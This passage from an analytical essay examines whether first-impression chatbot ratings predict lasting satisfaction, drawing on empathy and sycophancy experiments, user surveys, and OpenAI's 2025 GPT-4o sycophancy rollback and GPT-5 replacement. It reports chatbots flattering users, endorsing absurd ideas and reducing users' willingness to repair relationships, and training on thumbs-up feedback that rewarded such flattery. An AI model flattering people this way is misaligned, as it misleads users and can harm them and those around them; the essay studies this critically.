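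These findings make any later vote harder to interpret. If people who have used chatbot A for a month prefer it to B, A may be better, or they may have got used to it. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving A to some people and B to others, then having both groups compare the two with the names hidden. If each group prefers the chatbot it has been using, much of the preference comes from use.

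### Six weeks with an exercise coach

A chatbot's manner might also affect what people do without affecting how they rate it. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three versions of an exercise coach on WhatsApp. One had instructions not to show empathy, one showed the model's usual empathy, and one followed a method based on how health professionals respond to patients. Participants talked to the coach every 48 hours for six weeks. The version changed every week, so each person used all three twice.

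The coach without empathy often had the highest average ratings. On a five-point scale, participants rated their enjoyment of it at 3.86, compared with 3.70 for the most empathetic coach, and rated its advice slightly more useful. None of these differences was statistically significant. Many participants did not notice that the coach's manner had changed.

But people's intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, grew faster with the most empathetic coach. Each measure rose 0.011 points per day faster, which would add up to nearly half a point over six weeks. Average step counts did not differ significantly between the versions.

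Thirty-three people started the study, but Li and colleagues could analyse only 13. Both positive results were only just significant, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so one or both may be due to chance. Of the participants who dropped out, 50% had last talked to the coach without empathy, 33% to the standard one and 17% to the most empathetic one. If those percentages describe 9, 6 and 3 of the 18 people who did not finish, a split that uneven would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

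The study does not show that preferences reversed or that appeal faded. It is also a poor test of how people come to feel about one version, because the version changed weekly and a week with a warm coach could affect how the next one seems. Its most useful lesson is that the version people rate highest need not be the one with which they make the most progress towards exercising more.

### Flattering advice and its consequences

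Ratings and consequences diverge more clearly with flattery. Votes in several datasets slightly favour flattering answers, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined how flattery affects people who ask for advice about a quarrel.

In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which most readers of an online forum had blamed the person who posted about it. They read an AI answer that sided with either the poster or the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

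| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of answer quality | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Users gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise or make amends. In a later version of the study, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and again find that a single conversation is enough to reduce this willingness.

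The second experiment exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery because it used, as the comparison, a chatbot instructed to find the user's conduct unreasonable and morally unacceptable rather than a neutral adviser. The conflicts were also ambiguous, so some users may have been in the right and had little to apologise for. The first experiment is clearer on this point because outside readers had judged the dispute, but its participants had no real relationship to lose.

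Cheng and colleagues questioned participants once, right after the advice, so their experiments don't show whether its appeal fades or preferences reverse. Even a follow-up might not find a reversal. A shopper learns that a television lacks 8K resolution, but someone who never apologises to a friend may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship, and could remain satisfied with the advice for years. Part of the harm also falls on the friend, whom a survey of chatbot users would not reach.

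### Satisfaction among the users who stayed

Surveys of regular users cover months of experience at little cost, but they mostly reach people who kept using the product. For *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through technology forums, and used 237 of them to compare chatbots. About 80% of respondents who described their habits used a chatbot daily.

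On a five-point scale, Claude averaged 3.80, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78. Only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, so the survey could easily have missed a difference equivalent to a 50-point lead on Arena. Such a lead would correspond to about 0.27 points in this survey, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.35 for the gap between Claude and ChatGPT.

People who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it, with a correlation of 0.18. This could mean that people come to like the product more as they use it, but survivorship bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose 60 of 100 new users rate a chatbot 4 and the other 40 rate it 2, for an average of 3.2. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the average among those who remain rises to 3.5, even though no one has changed their rating.

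The survey reduces this bias a little because it covered every chatbot a person had used in the past six months, including any they had recently abandoned. It still misses people who left earlier or stopped using chatbots altogether. The bias also differs between chatbots. More than half of the ChatGPT users had been using it for over 18 months, while more than half of the DeepSeek users had started within the past six. ChatGPT's average may be high because unhappy users had already left, and DeepSeek's because it was still new to many of its users.

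There was a larger gap between people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT, who rated it 4.16, and those who had tried another first, who rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later chatbots against the first one they used, which would give an early product an advantage unrelated to the quality of its answers. But people who began with ChatGPT, disliked it and left are underrepresented in the first group, so survivorship bias may explain part of the gap.

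The survey asked each person once, so it can't show whether anyone's preference faded or reversed. To find that out, researchers would have to record people's ratings when they start using a chatbot and ask the same people again later, including those who have stopped using it.

### Why return visits and time spent mislead

The number of visits and minutes of use can both move in the opposite direction from satisfaction, so they are unreliable substitutes for delayed ratings. They are tempting because a company can count them for every user without surveying anyone.

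CollabLLM's users spent less time and were more satisfied. A company that treated longer conversations as better would have chosen an assistant that users found less satisfying. Short conversations are not a reliable sign of quality either, because a frustrated user may also leave early.

Return visits are more informative, since people tend to avoid a product that has disappointed them. But people may also return out of habit, or because of an attachment that doesn't benefit them. In the quarrel experiments, people said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that made them less willing to make amends. Warm chatbots increased people's desire for AI companionship without improving their wellbeing, and a month of personal conversations made people more inclined to have such conversations with an AI.

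Returning to a chatbot doesn't show that it is the user's favourite, since 82% of respondents in the survey by Awan and colleagues used at least two. People may also stop using a chatbot without being dissatisfied with it. Someone who stops talking to a chatbot exercise coach may have given up exercising, or may now exercise without needing reminders.

A return visit is the best evidence of lasting satisfaction when the user can easily switch to a rival and knows how the earlier answers turned out. A programmer who keeps several chatbots open and runs the code they write each day meets both conditions. Someone who returns to a chatbot for reassurance after a quarrel can switch just as easily, but may never find out whether its advice was good.

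## Two ChatGPT updates as evidence from deployed products

Two changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in 2025 bear on the sip-test claim. In April, it updated GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model at the time. People had liked the new version in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. In August, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less, and brought the old model back after users protested. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, but neither change was an experiment, so the causes are harder to establish.

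### How the April update became more flattering

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to memory.

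Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the main signal gives the frank answer 10 points and the flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 8. If the main signal has 60% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 8.0 to 6.8. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 7.0.

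People who press the thumbs buttons are rating answers to their own questions. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, suggested after the update that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues later made a similar conjecture.

### Why OpenAI launched the update

Engineers produced many candidate versions, and OpenAI used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them down to a handful. It then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users. According to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

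OpenAI says that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel before the launch to discuss the sycophancy problem. In both accounts, the experts noticed something that the user tests had missed.

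OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the experts' impressions against good scores and positive reactions from test users. It went with the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

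OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Dollard made almost exactly the same complaint about sip tests. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Did users change their minds?

The April update is good evidence that quick user feedback can favour a version the company soon regrets. It is weaker evidence that individual users changed their minds, because OpenAI has not reported asking the people in the A/B test again. The people who liked the update and the people who complained about it may have been different people.

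A product with many users can receive many complaints even when most users are content. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 of them had complained, OpenAI would have received 50,000 complaints, and most of the other users might still have favoured the update. OpenAI says it also looked at early usage and internal signals before acting, but it did not publish them.

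The speed of the reaction also counts against the idea that users slowly tired of flattery. Some people were judging flattery aimed at somebody else, and a person who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may find the same praise absurd in a stranger's screenshot. Others baited the chatbot to see how far its flattery would go. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima, describes a user who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live. The chatbot replied that they might be closer to that than they realised.

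Unlike a sip test, the A/B test measured how often people came back as well as which answers they preferred, and HH did well on both. The published accounts do not give the length of the test, so a longer one might have revealed a problem. But if people return partly because they enjoy flattery, counting their visits for another month could have made HH look even better.

### Changes to the launch checks

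OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with personality, reliability and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to consider an early trial phase for volunteers. Such a trial could resemble a home-use test if it ran long enough, although volunteers are likely to be unusually enthusiastic.

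In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company was working on ways to tell whether ChatGPT is useful to people over time, as well as whether they like an answer when they first read it. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI still tracked whether people returned, because it expected them to come back to a useful product, but it did not say how it would distinguish usefulness from habit or attachment.

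Commercial pressure also makes such measures hard to give up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

A test that looks at only one answer can miss sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. Of the failures it identified, 94% came after the first reply. This is partly expected, since an even spread over ten replies would put 90% of failures after the first. But 99% of the most severe failures also came after the first reply, where a one-turn test would have missed them.

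The same study shows how a company can overcorrect. When the researchers instructed GPT-6-Astra to prioritise accuracy, its failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% on sycophancy scenarios but rose from 0.9% to 15.5% on scenarios where some validation was appropriate. All eight models showed both changes, though the increase was statistically significant for only five. A user who finds a less flattering model cold may therefore have a legitimate complaint.

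### The replacement and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the document describing the new model's tests, lists reducing sycophancy as one of the aims. Passages quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive* give sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

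Users began protesting within hours of the launch. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes people who had lost a way of working from people who felt they had lost a companion. By Sunday, three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4o would return. Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reported that paying subscribers could then choose it again. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

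OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier. In a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model there on 13 February. It said that newer models now had more of the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

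The 0.1% figure understates how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been as easy to reach as the newer models. To Vima notes that only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and that they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. Even 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people. Still, most subscribers evidently did not want GPT-4o enough to select it each time.

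Besides low use, another reason for the retirement was that OpenAI found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm, people briefed on the decision told the Journal. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, and in March TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* reported that the anger had never quite faded. As of August 2026, developers could still use a version of the model from November 2024, but not the later one that ChatGPT users had missed.

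### Gans's comparison with New Coke

A week after the protest began, the economist Joshua Gans compared it to New Coke. In his view, ChatGPT users had spent months learning one model's quirks and building their work around it. GPT-5 might be better for most purposes, but its users had to do this again, at a time OpenAI chose. He argued that Apple can change its products more easily because customers lose little more than the price of a charging cable. He thought AI was more like Coke, because its value comes from experience and people want to change on their own terms.

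Gans is right about the forced replacement. Both companies replaced a familiar product with one that had done better in their own tests. In both cases, some customers objected to losing the choice as well as to the new product. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 #keep4o posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 29% appealed to users' rights or fair treatment.

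Having to learn a new model explains less of the protest than Gans's argument suggests. Of the posts in Wu's data that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship with the model, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and only 11% mentioned personalised help or a history of working together. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, and signs of dependence for work in 13%. People who had lost a workflow may have been less inclined to post under a campaign hashtag, so the 11% and 13% probably understate their share of all dissatisfied users.

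As with New Coke, blind tests showed little sign of how strongly people felt. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 people compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. Counting ties as half a win gives GPT-4o a lead of 17 rating points, close to Pepsi's lead over Coke in the Pepsi Challenge.

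Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if people liked the models equally. The test also covered only personal topics, such as venting and advice, where GPT-4o's warmth should have helped it most. Evaluators had to rate 13 aspects of each answer and write their reasons, which can change what people choose, as it did in the poster experiment.

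An anonymous developer ran a public blind test on the same two models. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind-test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that a slight majority of people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. The developer had told both models to write short answers without formatting so that voters could not recognise the models. This also removed some of the style that GPT-4o's admirers liked. People chose whether to post their results, so this test is weaker evidence than Surge AI's. Neither test suggests that most people strongly preferred the old model's answers when they could not see its name.

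| | New Coke | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old product withdrawn at launch | Yes | Yes |
| Blind comparison of new and old | New recipe won, 55–45 | Close, with no clear winner |
| Company announced the old product's return | After 79 days | Within 3 days |
| Later use of the old product | Coca-Cola Classic far outsold New Coke | 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day |

The last row seriously weakens the comparison. Customers went back to Coca-Cola Classic in large numbers, while nearly all ChatGPT users stayed with the newer models. The two outcomes are not strictly comparable, because Classic was on supermarket shelves while GPT-4o was in a submenu, and because OpenAI had improved GPT-5's successors in response to the complaints. But if most people had missed GPT-4o as much as Coke drinkers missed their old drink, far more subscribers should have looked for it.

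A second difference, which matters more for the sip-test claim, is that Coca-Cola replaced its old drink with a sweeter one that won quick tastings, while OpenAI replaced a flattering model, GPT-4o, with one that flattered less. According to people involved in training GPT-4o, researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to the model. So the model that people wanted back was partly a product of the same kind of quick comparison that Arena uses.

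### What long use did to GPT-4o's appeal

Some people wanted GPT-4o's flattery back after months of use, which suggests that first-impression appeal doesn't always fade. In the two-part model, the surviving fraction of GPT-4o's appeal may have been more than one for these users, meaning that it grew, because each conversation gave them more reason to trust GPT-4o or feel attached to it. The appeal that won the first comparison would then have become part of what they valued long term.

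The April and August protests also concerned similar products. In April, people complained that HH flattered them too much, and OpenAI withdrew it and went back to GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GG as sycophantic too, but OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The people who protested in August were therefore complaining about losing a milder form of the same flattery.

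These may have been different people. Or many users may like some warmth, but less than HH had. That would fit the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people preferred a moderately warm chatbot to a very warm one. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked HH.

We can't tell from the protest how common lasting attachment was. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, or about one for every 110,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and the average account posted almost ten times. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts. Most people attached to a chatbot won't join a campaign to save it, and neither will people who are indifferent, so the number of posts is a poor measure of the balance of opinion.

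Survivorship bias is another problem, because GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, long enough for people who disliked its manner to switch models or leave. In the controlled trial by Kirk and colleagues, which avoids this problem, the extra appeal of warm chatbots faded on average. A vocal minority could want GPT-4o back even if the average user had tired of it.

A lasting preference also does not prove that the model was good for the people who held it. To Vima describes one man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, but it also reports 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts and mental breakdowns among ChatGPT users. A support group says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has recorded involve GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model for so long that it would account for many of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.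 The lawsuits and the testimonials both concern people who used the model intensively, so they do not show its effect on a typical user.

Technical faults complicate the August case further. GPT-5 automatically sent each question to either a faster or a more careful model, and Altman said problems at launch had made it seem "way dumber". Some people who asked for GPT-4o may therefore have been reacting to these faults. Others had lost o3, an older reasoning model, or disliked having no choice of model.

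OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by replacing GPT-4o for a random half of its users. A month later, it could have asked both halves to choose between the models, first blind and then by name. If long-time users had picked GPT-4o only when they could see its name, that would have meant they were attached to the product they knew. If they had also picked it blind, and new users had not, that would have meant long use had changed which answers they liked.
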